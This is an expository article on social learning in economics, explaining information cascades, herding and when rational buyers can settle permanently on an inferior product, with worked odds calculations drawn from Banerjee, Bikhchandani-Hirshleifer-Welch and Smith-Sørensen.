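# Information cascades, the strength of private signals, and whether inferior products can prevail

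## What can a buyer learn from other people's purchases?

Economists use the term social learning for the way people revise their beliefs after watching what others do. A shopper who cannot tell which of two vacuum cleaners is better may look at which one her neighbours own, reasonably guessing that they had grounds for choosing it. Formal models of this behaviour date mostly from the early 1990s. Abhijit Banerjee showed that rational people who learn this way can all end up making the wrong choice, as did Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), independently, in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. Smith and Sørensen (2000), in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, then worked out how this danger depends on how strong any one person's private information can be. In markets, the question is whether an inferior product can keep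 its buyers for good, even though every one of them is sensible and together they know enough to identify the better product.

### The model

Two products, A and B, sell at the same fixed price. One is better for everyone, but nobody knows which, and at the outset each is equally likely to be the better one. Buyers arrive one at a time, in an order they all know, and each buys once. Before choosing, a buyer sees every earlier purchase but not the reasons for it. She also has a private signal, which is information about quality that only she has, such as what she learned from a trial, an inspection or a friend's advice.

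All signals are equally reliable, and someone who already knew which product was better could not use one buyer's signal to help predict another's. Buyers know how reliable the signals are, and they know that other buyers reason as well as they do. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch modelled a decision to adopt or reject a single behaviour, and noted that their model also covers a choice between any two actions. Chen (2026), in *Herding with Multiple States*, still uses essentially this game as the canonical model, but allows for more than two possible states of the world.

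The later arguments depend mostly on two features of purchases. Each buyer chooses only for herself and gains nothing by informing later buyers. Later buyers can see what she bought but not how sure she was, so a buyer who is 51% sure of A leaves the same record as one who is 99% sure.

### Updating in odds

The arithmetic is easiest in odds. The odds for A are the probability that A is better divided by the probability that B is better, so a probability of 70% is odds of 7 to 3, and even chances are odds of 1. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then becomes a multiplication:

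*odds for A, all things considered = public odds × private odds*

The public odds are the odds that A is better, given the earlier purchases. The private odds are the probability of this buyer's signal if A is better, divided by its probability if B is better. Once we fix which product is better, her signal is independent of everything that happened before she arrived, so we can multiply the public and private odds to get her overall odds that A is better. She buys A if these odds are above 1 and B if they are below 1.

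Each set of odds has a matching probability. A buyer's *private belief* is the probability that A is better given only her own signal. The *public belief* is the probability that A is better given only the purchases everyone can see. Hann-Caruthers, Martynov and Tamuz (2017), in *The speed of sequential asymptotic learning*, describe it as the belief of an outside observer who sees the choices but has no signal. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in their survey *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, call it the social belief and take logarithms, which turns the multiplication into a sum.

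Suppose a signal favours the better product 70% of the time. If A is better, a buyer has a 70% chance of a signal for A; if B is better, she has a 30% chance of one. A signal for A therefore has odds of 7/3 and a signal for B has odds of 3/7. When the odds come to exactly 1 the buyer tosses a coin, as in the 1992 paper. Here is what happens if the first two buyers both choose A:

| Buyer | Purchases so far | Public odds for A | If her signal favours A | If her signal favours B |
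|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1 | 7/3, buys A | 3/7, buys B |
| 2 | A | 7/3 | 49/9, buys A | 1, tosses a coin |
| 3 | A, A | 119/39 (about 3.05) | about 7.12, buys A | about 1.31, buys A |

Buyer 1 has only her signal to guide her, so her purchase reveals it and the public odds move to 7/3. Buyer 2's purchase reveals less, because she buys A whenever her signal favours A and half the time when it favours B. The chance that she buys A is 0.7 + 0.15 = 0.85 if A is better and 0.3 + 0.35 = 0.65 if B is better. Her purchase of A therefore multiplies the public odds by 0.85/0.65, or about 1.31. Seeing her signal itself would have multiplied them by 2.33 if it favoured A or by 0.43 if it favoured B.

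If buyer 2 had bought B instead, everyone would know that her signal favoured B, because with a signal for A she would have bought A. Her signal would cancel buyer 1's, the public odds would return to 1, and buyer 3 would be in the same position as buyer 1.

### Herds and cascades

Buyer 3 in the table buys A whatever her signal. This is an *information cascade*, in which a buyer's choice no longer depends on her private signal, so later buyers learn nothing from it. The public odds stay at 3.05, and every later buyer faces the same calculation as buyer 3. A *herd* occurs when, from some buyer on, everyone buys the same product, whether or not their choices depend on their signals. In this example the cascade produces a herd, which is why people often use the words interchangeably, but either can occur without the other.

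A cascade need not produce a lasting herd. If buyer 50 has an unusually good source, right 90% of the time, and it favours B, her odds for A are 3.05 divided by 9, about 0.34, and she buys B. This ends the run of A purchases, even though buyers 3 to 49 were all in a cascade. Bikhchandani and colleagues make the general point in their survey that better-informed latecomers can break a cascade.

The opposite case, a herd in which nobody is ever in a cascade, requires signals of many different strengths. Ohio State University's *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, a set of lecture notes on Smith and Sørensen's article, gives a convenient example. Each buyer's signal is a number *s* between 0 and 1. If A is better, all values are equally likely. If B is better, the density is 3/2 − *s*, so low values are more likely than high ones. A buyer's private odds for A are then 1/(3/2 −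 *s*), which rise from 2/3 at *s* = 0 to 2 at *s* = 1.

When A and B start as equally good bets, a buyer ignores her signal only if the public odds for A reach 3/2 or fall to 1/2, which never happens. If every buyer so far has chosen A, the odds climb from 1 to 1.333, 1.455, 1.488, 1.497 and onward but stay below 1.5, so a weak enough signal would still make the next buyer choose B. If A is the better product, the chance of that is 1/2 for the first buyer, then 1/6, 1/22, 1/86, 1/342 and so on, and it shrinks by a factor of roughly four each time. Multiplying together the chances of not choosing B gives a probability of about 39% that every buyer in an endless sequence chooses A, even though each one uses her signal.

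Smith and Sørensen (1996) write in the working-paper version of their article that "Cascades might never arise, even though herds must." An observer can't tell from sales figures alone whether a herd is also a cascade, because a buyer who ignored her signal and a buyer whose signal agreed with the crowd make the same purchase. In *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, Çelen and Kariv (2004) had to elicit their subjects' beliefs to tell cascades and herds apart.

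Researchers use these terms inconsistently. Banerjee's "herding" is close to what others call a cascade, and Chen uses the word for a failure of learning, so it does not cover a herd on the better product.

### What it means for the worse product to prevail

*Asymptotic learning* means that the public belief converges to the truth, that is, to 1 if A is better and to 0 if B is better. In this model, that is equivalent to all buyers from some point on choosing the better product. It is also equivalent to the probability that the *n*th buyer chooses correctly tending to 1 as *n* grows.

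An inferior product *prevails*, as the term is used here, when a permanent herd forms on it, meaning that from some buyer on, everyone buys it. This strict definition excludes a product that leads for twenty years and then collapses, as well as one that keeps a third of the market.

The model gives only the probability of such an outcome, which Chen calculates from the public belief that A is better. If that belief settles at a value *p* between 1/2 and 1, everyone ends up buying A, and A is the wrong choice with probability 1 − *p*. In the lecture-note example, the public odds in a herd on A approach 3/2, a belief of 60%, so four in ten of those herds are on the worse product.

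### If buyers could see each other's signals

To see how much information is lost when buyers see only purchases, suppose they could also see every earlier signal. The purchases would then add nothing, because each buyer's signal contains everything she had to contribute. If signals are right 70% of the time, as before, and *k* of the first *n* favoured A, the public odds in favour of A are (7/3) raised to the power 2*k* − *n*. The exponent is the number of signals for A minus the number for B.

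If A is better, the law of large numbers implies that the share of signals favouring A approaches 70% as the number of signals, *n*, grows. A's lead over B then grows like 0.4*n*, and the odds that A is better, which are 7/3 to the power of that lead, go to infinity. A typical run of 100 signals has 70 for A and 30 for B, which gives odds of (7/3) to the 40th power, or roughly 500 trillion to one. Even a buyer who can count only ten earlier signals along with her own picks the better product about 92% of the time, and with twenty, about 97%.

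When buyers can see earlier buyers' private signals, lasting herds form only on the better product. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) explain that even when a buyer goes against her own signal, later buyers can still use it, and a long enough run of signals against the leading product will change their choices. When only purchases are visible, later buyers learn nothing from a signal that its owner ignored. Buyers collectively have the same information in both cases, so any permanent mistake in the purchases-only model occurs because purchases don't reveal all of it.

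### Other reasons for buying what everyone buys

Many markets tip towards one product for reasons unrelated to learning, which the model deliberately omits. The most important of these is network effects. In *Network Effects*, Easley and Kleinberg (2012) distinguish between imitating others because their behaviour conveys what they know and imitating them because doing the same thing brings a direct benefit. For example, a messaging service is more useful when one's friends are on it, whatever they knew when they signed up.

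The classic model of the direct benefit is by W. Brian Arthur. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) shows that when two technologies each improve as more people adopt them, chance events early on can lock the economy into a path that is not necessarily efficient. In an earlier working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), the adopters are perfectly informed when they choose. Some naturally prefer A and others B, and they arrive in random order. Suppose an A-lover values A at 10 and B at 6, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 1 to its value. Once B is more than four adopters ahead, even the A-lovers buy B, and from then on its lead can only grow.

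In Arthur's simplest example, cars have just arrived on an island and drivers may use either side of the road. Everyone soon drives on the same side, though nobody has learned anything about which side is better.

If someone published a flawless test of both products, a herd that had settled on the worse one through learning would break up at once. Arthur's lock-in would survive, because his buyers had no doubts for the test to remove, and because the popular technology really is the better purchase for the next buyer, given how many others already have it. The model of A and B assumes that popularity adds nothing to a product's value. Danenberg and Wolitzky (2026), in *Social Learning*, call this case pure social learning. Their running example is vaccination, though they acknowledge that real vaccination also directly affects other people's payoffs. Actual markets also often combine learning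 with direct effects, so a lopsided market share is weak evidence for either mechanism alone.

Pressure to conform can also lead people to make the same choice. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch note that people may conform because others punish deviation or because they like doing what others do, and they give bell-bottom jeans as an example of the second. They argue that such conformity grows stronger as more people join in, whereas a cascade rests on little evidence, so a modest piece of public news can upset it.

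Reputation is the hardest of these causes to separate from learning. In a 1990 model by David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein, a manager copies the previous manager's investment to look able, whatever she thinks of the investment. But Smith and Sørensen (2018), in the encyclopedia article *Observational Learning*, report that Marco Ottaviani and Peter Sørensen later found that the same mechanism drives reputational herding and herding from learning, once Scharfstein and Stein's assumption that the managers' signals are correlated is dropped. The issue hardly arises for a household buying a vacuum cleaner, since nobody is judging its choice, but it could matter a good deal for a purchasing manager who has to defend the order to a boss.

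## How can rational buyers settle on the worse product?

In the example where signals are right 70% of the time, two purchases of A were enough to make the third buyer ignore her own signal. The same happens at any reliability. Let *p*, between 1/2 and 1, be the probability that a signal favours the better product, and suppose that a buyer who finds the products equally promising tosses a coin. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch begin with this binary model, which is simple enough for us to calculate how often the worse product wins.

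### A lead of two purchases

Suppose that the first two buyers both bought A and that buyer 3 has a signal for B. Her signal cancels buyer 1's, so her decision depends on what she can infer from buyer 2's purchase. Buyer 2 may have had a signal for A, or she may have had one for B and tossed a coin. Given that buyer 1 bought A, the chance that buyer 2 does too is (1 + *p*)/2 if A is better and (2 − *p*)/2 if B is better. The ratio gives odds of (1 + *p*)/(2 − *p*) that A is better, or a probability of (*p* + 1)/3. Ohio State University's *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Exchange as Informational Cascades*, a set of lecture notes on the 1992 article, gives the same figure. This probability is above 1/2 whenever *p* is, so buyer 3 buys A against her own signal and a cascade begins.

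Since one purchase of each product brings the public odds back to 1, buyers need to know only how far one product is ahead. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch point out that total sales figures are as useful to buyers as the full history. When sales are level, a buyer follows her signal. When one product leads by a single purchase, she buys it if her signal favors it and tosses a coin otherwise. A lead of two starts a cascade. The Ohio State notes compare the process to a tennis game at deuce, which continues until one player leads by two points.

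### The chance of a correct cascade

Since the market is back where it started whenever sales are level, we can take the buyers in pairs. If A is the better product, a pair that starts level has three possible outcomes:

| What the pair buys | Probability | With *p* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Both buy A (correct cascade) | *p*(1 + *p*)/2 | 0.595 |
| Both buy B (wrong cascade) | (1 − *p*)(2 − *p*)/2 | 0.195 |
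| One of each (still undecided) | *p*(1 − *p*) | 0.21 |

The probability that no cascade has started after the first two buyers is at most 1/4, and each further pair of buyers multiplies it by the same factor. After ten buyers it is below 0.1%, even when signals are barely better than guesses. Because it shrinks towards zero, a cascade eventually starts with probability 1. With *p* = 0.7, an average of about two and a half buyers choose before the cascade starts.

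An undecided pair changes nothing, so the chance that the eventual cascade is correct is the chance that a pair is correct divided by the chance that it is decided:

*chance of a correct cascade = p(p + 1) / (2(1 − p + p²))*

| Accuracy of one buyer alone (*p*) | Correct cascade | Wrong cascade | Share of the possible improvement achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 63% | 37% | 8% |
| 70% | 75% | 25% | 18% |
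| 90% | 94% | 6% | 40% |

The last column gives the gain over a lone buyer as a share of the gain from certainty. Late buyers would approach certainty if they could see all the earlier signals. In their survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues show that this share is always below one half and falls to zero as signals become very noisy, so watching others helps least when buyers' own information is weakest.

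Buyers' accuracy improves only a little, and most of that improvement comes early. Buyer 2 is right with probability *p*, the same as if she had ignored buyer 1, because whenever her signal conflicts with buyer 1's purchase, she is indifferent. With *p* = 0.7, buyer 3 is right 74% of the time and the millionth buyer 75%.

These figures depend on the assumption that an indifferent buyer tosses a coin. In a revised version of the survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues assume instead that she follows her own signal, so both purchases in a pair reveal the buyers' signals. This seemingly small change substantially raises the chance of a correct cascade, to *p*²/(*p*² + (1 − *p*)²), or 84% for *p* = 0.7. About one market in six still settles permanently on the worse product.

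Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch prove that a cascade eventually starts with any finite number of possible signal values, not just two, provided that higher signals are consistently better news and no product's true value exactly equals its cost. If no cascade had started after a great many purchases, each purchase would have revealed some information, and together they would have made the public belief nearly certain. No single signal could then outweigh that belief, so a cascade would start. In practice, a cascade usually starts much earlier than this argument requires, on far less evidence, which is why it can be wrong.

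### The information externality

*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) illustrates the problem with two neighbouring restaurants. Before anyone has a signal, restaurant A has a 51% chance of being better. A hundred diners arrive one by one. Ninety-nine have signals for B, but the one with a signal for A arrives first and goes to A. The second diner's signal cancels the first diner's, so she relies on the initial odds, which slightly favour A, and also goes there. She would have done so whatever her signal, so the third diner learns nothing from her choice and does the same. All hundred eat at A, although their signals together make it practically certain that B is better.

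If the second diner had followed her own signal, the third would have gone to B, and so would everyone else. Her decision was sensible for her but left the other ninety-eight worse off. Economists call this kind of effect an externality, a consequence for other people that the person deciding has no reason to take into account. Banerjee calls this one the herd externality, and later writers mostly call it the information externality.

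In the market for A and B, with *p* = 0.7 and two purchases of A so far, buyer 3's chance of choosing correctly would fall from 75.3% to 70% if she followed her own signal anyway. If everyone knew she was doing so, buyer 4 would have a third signal to go on, and her chance would rise from 75.3% to 80.6%, a gain equal to buyer 3's loss. Buyer 5 and everyone after her would do at least as well, since they could always copy buyer 4. Buyer 3 would thus lose about five percentage points and an unlimited number of later buyers would each gain at least five, but she would get no share of their gain.

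### Order of arrival and fashion leaders

The same set of signals can produce opposite outcomes depending on the order in which they arrive. If the first four signals favour A, A, B and B, in that order, everyone buys A for ever, but if they arrive as B, B, A and A, everyone buys B. Two markets with the same two products and equally well-informed buyers may therefore settle on different products.

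Early buyers matter even more if one of them is known to be better informed. Suppose that buyer 1's signal is right 71% of the time and everyone else's 70%. Buyer 2 is no longer indifferent when her signal conflicts with buyer 1's choice. She copies buyer 1, whose signal is slightly stronger, and so does everyone after her. The whole market then depends on one signal and is right 71% of the time. If buyer 1's signal were right only 69% of the time, buyer 2 would follow her own, both purchases would be informative, and the market would settle on the better product about 80% of the time. Raising the first buyer's accuracy by two percentage points therefore lowers the market's by about nine.

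Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch call such a buyer a fashion leader. They think that when people can choose when to act, the well-informed will often go first because they gain least from waiting to see what others do. Some institutions deliberately reverse this order. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention in their survey that, according to the Talmud, judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted from least to most senior, and that some courts still do something similar. The first buyer dominates completely partly because the model has only two signal values. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch acknowledge in their 1992 paper that such dominance is often unrealistic, and that with richer signals the first buyer would instead have disproportionate influence.

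### Why a cascade is fragile

A cascade on A that has lasted for a million purchases rests on the same evidence as when it began. With *p* = 0.7, the public odds for A are about 3 to 1. Suppose a magazine publishes a test that favours B and is right 65% of the time, less reliable than any one buyer's signal. The public odds for A drop to about 1.6. A buyer with a signal for B then has odds of about 0.7 for A and buys B, while one with a signal for A still buys A. Purchases reveal buyers' signals again, and the next buyer has roughly a 45% chance of choosing B. Any published test that favoured B and was right more than 57% of the time would break the cascade.

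The revised survey gives a general reason for this weakness. Once the public belief is stronger than the strongest signal a single buyer can have, the next buyer ignores her own signal and the public belief stops changing. The purchase that takes the belief past that point can add at most one more signal's worth of evidence. The public evidence behind a herd is therefore never worth more than two of the strongest possible signals, however long the herd grows.

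A broken cascade may form again on the same product, but buyers eventually settle on the better product if there is always some minimum chance of another independent public signal before each purchase. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch calculated how quickly this happens when signals are right 75% of the time. The probability that a correct cascade is under way at the thousandth buyer is 81% with no public signals, 86% with an average of one per thousand buyers and 98% with an average of ten.

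Public news that comes before the first purchase can harm later buyers. In an example from the same paper, a person deciding whether to adopt something has one of three signals, and someone with the middle one only just adopts. An unfavourable public signal that is right just 51% of the time is enough to make that person reject instead. The second person then can't tell whether a rejection came from a bad signal or a middle one, and her expected gain falls from 0.0425 to 0.0311. This can't happen once a cascade has started, because purchases then carry no information for the news to obscure.

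A herd can reverse just because buyers suspect that the better product has changed. Suppose that signals are right 90% of the time and that after buyer 100 there is a 10% chance that the better product is chosen again at random, which gives a 5% chance that it changes. If buyer 101's signal goes against the herd, she now puts the chance that the herd is right at 48.8%, so she follows her signal. If buyer 102 has the same signal, the herd reverses. The paper puts the probability of a reversal at no less than 9.35%, nearly twice the 5% probability that the better product changed.

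### Banerjee's model

Banerjee's formal model has a continuum of options, one for each number between 0 and 1. One option pays a prize and the others pay nothing. At the outset, every option is equally likely to be the right one. Each buyer has probability α of receiving a signal that points to an option. That option is the right one with probability β, and otherwise it is chosen at random. Buyers see what earlier buyers chose, but not whether they had signals.

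When there are infinitely many options, two false signals almost never point to the same one. So if a buyer's signal points to an option that an earlier buyer chose based on their own signal, the later buyer can be sure their signal is correct.

Banerjee needs some conventions for ties, and he picks ones that keep herding to a minimum. A buyer without a signal chooses option 0 if everyone before her has. A buyer who is indifferent between her own signal and someone else's choice follows her signal. One who is indifferent between several earlier choices copies the highest-numbered. The rational rules are then as follows:

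- A buyer whose signal matches an earlier choice takes that option.
- A buyer whose signal matches nothing follows it, as long as no option other than 0 has been the choice of more than one person.
- A buyer without a signal chooses 0 if everyone else has, and otherwise copies the highest-numbered choice so far, unless some other option apart from 0 already has two takers.
- Once an option other than 0 has two takers, everyone without a matching signal joins them. If two options qualify, they join the lower-numbered one, because only a buyer with a matching signal would have been its second taker.

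The important case is again the third buyer, when the first two have chosen the same option and her own signal favours a different one. The first buyer must have had a signal, because otherwise she would have chosen 0, and that signal is as likely to be right as the third buyer's. The second buyer may have had no signal and copied the first, but she may also have had a matching signal, so the shared choice is more likely to be right than the third buyer's signal. The odds in its favour are 1 + αβ/(1 − α). If α and β are both 1/2, the odds are 3 to 2, so the third buyer abandons her signal on weak evidence, much as buyer 3 does in the binary model.

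A herd on a wrong option begins when the first buyer with a signal has a false one, any buyers with signals who follow her directly have false ones too, and then someone without a signal arrives and copies. From that point even a buyer with a true signal ignores it, because it matches nothing anyone has chosen. Adding up the probabilities for every possible length of the initial run gives Banerjee's formula:

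*chance that nobody ever picks the right option = (1 − α)(1 − β) / (1 − α(1 − β))*

Suppose buyers choose in turn after seeing earlier choices, and each has probability α of receiving a private signal, which is true with probability β. If there are many buyers, the probability that none of them chooses the right option doesn't depend on how many there are. It is one in three when α and β are both 1/2, and 82% when α is 1/2 but only one signal in ten is true. If buyers couldn't see each other's choices, a fraction αβ of a large population would choose correctly, so somebody would almost certainly find the right option.

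Observation works better than that comparison suggests. With α and β at 1/2, isolated buyers would be right only a quarter of the time, whereas a market of buyers who watch each other ends up with nearly everyone choosing the right option two times in three. The better objection is that buyers could make far better use of the same signals. Banerjee shows that if the first *n* buyers had to choose without seeing one another, any option that two of them picked would have to be right, and everyone after them could follow it. With a large enough population and a suitable *n*, almost everyone would then choose correctly.

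He also considers whether a reward for originality would prevent herding. If the first person to choose the right option gets a larger prize than the rest, buyers with signals may keep following their own signals against a bigger crowd. But unless the prize is considerably larger, they join the crowd just as early as before, and it seems unlikely that anyone would pay restaurant customers such a prize.

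### When a wider choice helps

Buyers in Banerjee's model herd even though they have infinitely many options. Herding therefore doesn't require a choice between only two products, which lets a buyer express very little of what she knows.

Buyers in Banerjee's prize model can settle on the worse product because a near miss is worth nothing. A buyer torn between the crowd's option and the one her own signal favors gains nothing by choosing something in between, so over a wide range of evidence she does exactly what the crowd does. Banerjee contrasts this with a model in which people take turns guessing an unknown average and lose more the further off they are. Each person there shifts her guess a little in response to her own signal, later people can work out the signal from the shift, and the guesses converge on the truth. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch attribute the wrong cascades in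 Banerjee's prize model to this "degenerate payoff function."

Lee (1993), in *On the convergence of informational cascades*, established a necessary and sufficient condition for choices to converge on the best one given the truth. According to the survey, incorrect cascades always arise in his setting when choices are discrete, and they can arise even when choices fill several separate intervals. Huck and Oechssler (1997), in *Informational Cascades with Continuous Action Spaces*, used a simple counterexample to refute some economists' conclusion that continuous choices rule out cascades.

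Ali (2018), in *On the role of responsiveness in rational herds*, calls a decision problem responsive if small changes in belief change the best choice. Buyers in a responsive problem always learn the truth, whatever their signals are like. Suppose a buyer chooses a number between 0 and 1 and loses the square of its distance from the truth, which is 1 if A is better and 0 if B is. Her best choice is her probability that A is better, so later buyers can infer her belief from it. If the highest number allowed is 3/4, she chooses 3/4 at every belief above that level, and a cascade can start there, even though she still has a continuum of choices.

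Adding a few options can make matters worse. Bikhchandani and colleagues show this in their survey with the same squared loss and signals that are right 70% of the time. When the only choices are 0 and 1, the first buyer follows her signal. If a compromise at 1/2 is added, she takes it whatever her signal, because her expected loss falls from 0.3 to 0.25. Everyone after her does the same, so buyers learn nothing from earlier choices. Five evenly spaced options do much better, because a buyer who is 70% sure of A now picks 3/4. But if signals are right only 51% of the time, even 49 options are too few, because the next option above 1/2 is about 0.521 and a belief of 0.51 is closer to 1/2.

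### What the two models have in common

In Banerjee's model, a herd begins when someone who knows nothing copies, and he emphasizes the externality. In Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch's model, two buyers in a row with the same signal are enough to start a herd, and they emphasize how easily it breaks up. In both models, people choose in a fixed order for their own benefit, and later people see the earlier choices but not the reasons for them. The same choice is also best over a range of beliefs, so purchases can stop revealing signals while most of the information is still private.

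Both models also limit how sure a buyer can be from her own signal alone, to at most *p* in the binary model and β in Banerjee's. A modest amount of public evidence can therefore outweigh any private signal. Ali shows that when choices are unresponsive, as they must be with only two products, buyers are certain to learn the truth if and only if private signals can be arbitrarily strong.

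## What changes when private signals can be arbitrarily strong?

Both 1992 models limit how sure any one buyer can be. Smith and Sørensen asked what happens without that limit, when there is always a chance that the next buyer has a signal strong enough to justify going against the crowd.

### Bounded and unbounded signals

Signals are *bounded* if private beliefs always stay at least some fixed distance from 0 and 1. For example, a signal that is right 70% of the time is bounded, because it leaves a buyer with a private belief of either 30% or 70%. Signals are *unbounded* if private beliefs can come arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1, though perhaps very rarely. The theory excludes signals that settle the question outright, so private beliefs are never exactly 0 or 1. Signals with finitely many possible values are therefore always bounded, since one of those values must be the strongest.

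The definitions concern the beliefs a signal can produce, not its numerical range. Bikhchandani and colleagues illustrate this with two signals that are both numbers *s* between 0 and 1. The first has density 2*s* if A is better and 2 − 2*s* if B is better. A buyer's private odds for A are then *s*/(1 − *s*), so her private belief is *s*, which can be anything between 0 and 1. The second has densities 1/2 + *s* and 3/2 − *s*. Its private odds run only from 1/3 to 3, so private beliefs stay between 25% and 75%.

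A model in *A Practical Approach to Social Learning* (Ban and Koren, 2020) gives both signals a more natural interpretation. Each buyer gets a tip in favour of one product from a source whose reliability only she knows. The two examples differ only in how reliable a source can be. If reliability is equally likely to be anywhere between 50% and 100%, some buyers have nearly infallible sources, and private beliefs have the same distribution as in the first example. If it is equally likely to be anywhere between 50% and 75%, private beliefs have the same distribution as in the second.

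A signal that can take any value may still be bounded in strength. Suppose an inspection gives a reading that averages 1 if A is better and 0 if B is better, plus a random error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, higher readings are always stronger evidence for A, and the private odds grow without limit. If they follow a Laplace distribution with a scale of 1, which makes large errors much more common, the odds never exceed about 2.7 to 1. A buyer who gets a reading of 50 then learns little more than that the error was large.

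When private signals can be arbitrarily strong, very strong ones can still be rare. In the first example, before anyone knows which product is better, a buyer has a 1% chance of a private belief below 1% and a 0.1% chance of one below 0.1%. Such beliefs are much rarer with normally distributed errors. *On the Inefficiency of Social Learning* (Brandl, Huang and Jain, 2026) points out that the chance of a private belief below *q* then falls faster than any power of *q* as *q* approaches zero.

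### The result for two products and shared tastes

Smith and Sørensen proved that a herd eventually forms whether private signals are bounded or unbounded. If they are unbounded, the herd chooses the better product with probability 1. If they are bounded, the herd has a positive probability of choosing the worse one, unless buyers were certain to choose the better product from the start.

With two possible states of the world, neither the initial odds nor the stakes affect which case applies. Chen notes that the answer is the same for every starting belief that gives both states some chance. *Beyond Unbounded Beliefs* (2021) makes a similar point about preferences: with two states, signals that guarantee learning in one non-trivial decision problem guarantee it in all of them.

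The stakes can still affect what people do before they settle on a decision. In an example from Smith and Sørensen, people decide in turn whether to make an investment that gains *u* if conditions are good and loses 1 if they are bad. Their private beliefs that conditions are good lie between 40% and 67%. If good and bad conditions are equally likely at the start, everyone invests from the outset when *u* is at least 1.5, and nobody ever invests when *u* is at most 0.5. Between those values, the first people to decide use their signals, but later people may still herd on the wrong decision. With the unbounded signal from the previous subsection, people would settle on the right decision for any positive *u*.

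### An unbounded example

Take the signal with densities 2*s* and 2 − 2*s*, and let the public odds for A be *L*. A buyer's overall odds are *L* × *s*/(1 − *s*), so she buys A if *s* is above a cutoff of *x* = 1/(1 + *L*). The chance of this is 1 − *x*² if A is better and (1 − *x*)² if B is better. Her purchase of A therefore multiplies the public odds by the ratio of the two:

*(1 − x²) / (1 − x)² = (1 + x) / (1 − x) = (L + 2) / L*

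Each purchase of the leading product raises the odds in its favour from *L* to *L* + 2, however many people have already bought it. Starting from even odds, a run of A purchases raises them to 3, 5, 7 and so on with no upper limit, reaching 201 to 1 after a hundred purchases.

In this example, a long herd on A is strong evidence that A is better, unlike a cascade, in which later purchases add no information. Each buyer in the herd could have had a signal strong enough to make her choose B, so each purchase of A tells later buyers something. If B is better, the chance that the first ten buyers all choose A is about 3%. For the first hundred it is about 0.3%, and it continues to fall towards zero as the number of buyers grows.

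### Why the public belief converges to the truth

The general proof starts from the fact that the public belief is a martingale, meaning that its expected value after the next purchase equals its current value. If an observer expected the next purchase to raise her belief in A on average, she should already have raised it. In the unbounded example, the public belief after one purchase of A is 75%. The next buyer chooses A with probability 27/32, which raises the belief to 5/6, and B with probability 5/32, which lowers it to 3/10. The average of these two beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, is 75%.

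A martingale that always stays between 0 and 1 must converge. Suppose a ticket pays one dollar if A turns out to be better, and its price always equals the public belief. The price is fair, so no trading strategy makes money on average. Consider a trader who buys a ticket whenever the price falls below 40 cents and sells it when the price rises above 60. Each completed trade earns at least 20 cents, and she can lose at most 40 cents on an unsold ticket. If she completed more than two trades on average, her average profit would be positive, so the expected number of these swings is at most two. The same reasoning applies to any pair of prices, so the public belief cannot swing back and forth forever and must converge.

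The public belief cannot converge to certainty that the wrong product is better. Among markets where the public belief that A is better ever falls to 0.1% or below, A is the better product in at most one in a thousand. The same reasoning applies to any number smaller than 0.1%, so the probability that the belief goes to 0 when A is better must be zero.

Now suppose the belief settles in between, at 90% for instance. With unbounded signals, there is some chance that the next buyer's private belief is below 10%, in which case she buys B. This is more likely if B is better, so either purchase is informative. In the worked example, buying A moves the odds from 9 to 11, and buying B moves them to about 0.47. Near 90%, every purchase moves the belief by an amount that does not shrink, but a belief that is settling must move in ever smaller steps. The belief therefore can't settle at 90%, or at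 any other value strictly between 0 and 1. Since it has to settle somewhere, it must converge to the truth.

Bikhchandani and colleagues reach the same contradiction with a different argument. If the public belief stayed near 90%, an observer would see an endless series of purchases, each roughly as informative as the others. By the law of large numbers, she would become certain which product was better, so the belief could not have stayed near 90%.

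Any purchase of the less favoured product moves the public belief to the other side of 1/2, and a belief that converges to 0 or 1 can cross 1/2 only finitely many times. From some buyer on, everyone buys the better product.

This proof assumes buyers know how reliable signals are in general, because otherwise they could not work out how much a purchase reveals. *Learning about Informativeness* (2024) instead lets people be unsure whether signals are informative at all. Learning is then far from guaranteed, even with unbounded signals. It depends on whether uninformative signals produce extreme beliefs more or less often than informative ones.

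### Bounded signals and limit cascades

With bounded signals the public belief can never approach certainty, because it stops moving once it outweighs the strongest opposing signal. In the example with densities 1/2 + *s* and 3/2 − *s*, that signal gives odds of 3 to 1. The first buyer chooses A if *s* is above 1/2. This has probability 5/8 if A is better and 3/8 if B is better, so her purchase of A takes the odds to 5/3. In general, another purchase of A takes the odds from *L* to *L*(3*L* + 7)/(5*L* + 1). This gives 1.67, 2.14, 2.46 and so on, always rising but never reaching 3. Here are both examples side by side:

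| Purchases so far, all of A | Unbounded: odds for A | Unbounded: chance of B next, if B is better | Bounded: odds for A | Bounded: chance of B next, if B is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 75% | 1 | 63% |
| 1 | 3 | 44% | 1.67 | 34% |
| 2 | 5 | 31% | 2.14 | 20% |
| 3 | 7 | 23% | 2.46 | 11% |
| 4 | 9 | 19% | 2.66 | 7% |
| 8 | 17 | 11% | 2.95 | 1% |

In the bounded example, each purchase of A multiplies the remaining distance to 3 by about 5/8, and the chance that the next buyer chooses B shrinks at about the same rate. This chance falls so fast that a purchase of B may never happen. If B is the better product, the probability that every buyer in an endless sequence chooses A is about 15% in the bounded example and zero in the unbounded one.

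This is a *limit cascade*, in which the public belief approaches the point where signals stop mattering but never reaches it, and the herd may be wrong. No buyer ignores her signal, so each purchase of A is slightly informative, but even an endless run of purchases provides only a finite amount of information, in this case odds of 3 to 1. The lecture-note example in which the odds climbed towards 1.5 without reaching it is another limit cascade. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that limit cascades are as fragile as cascades, and for the same reason.

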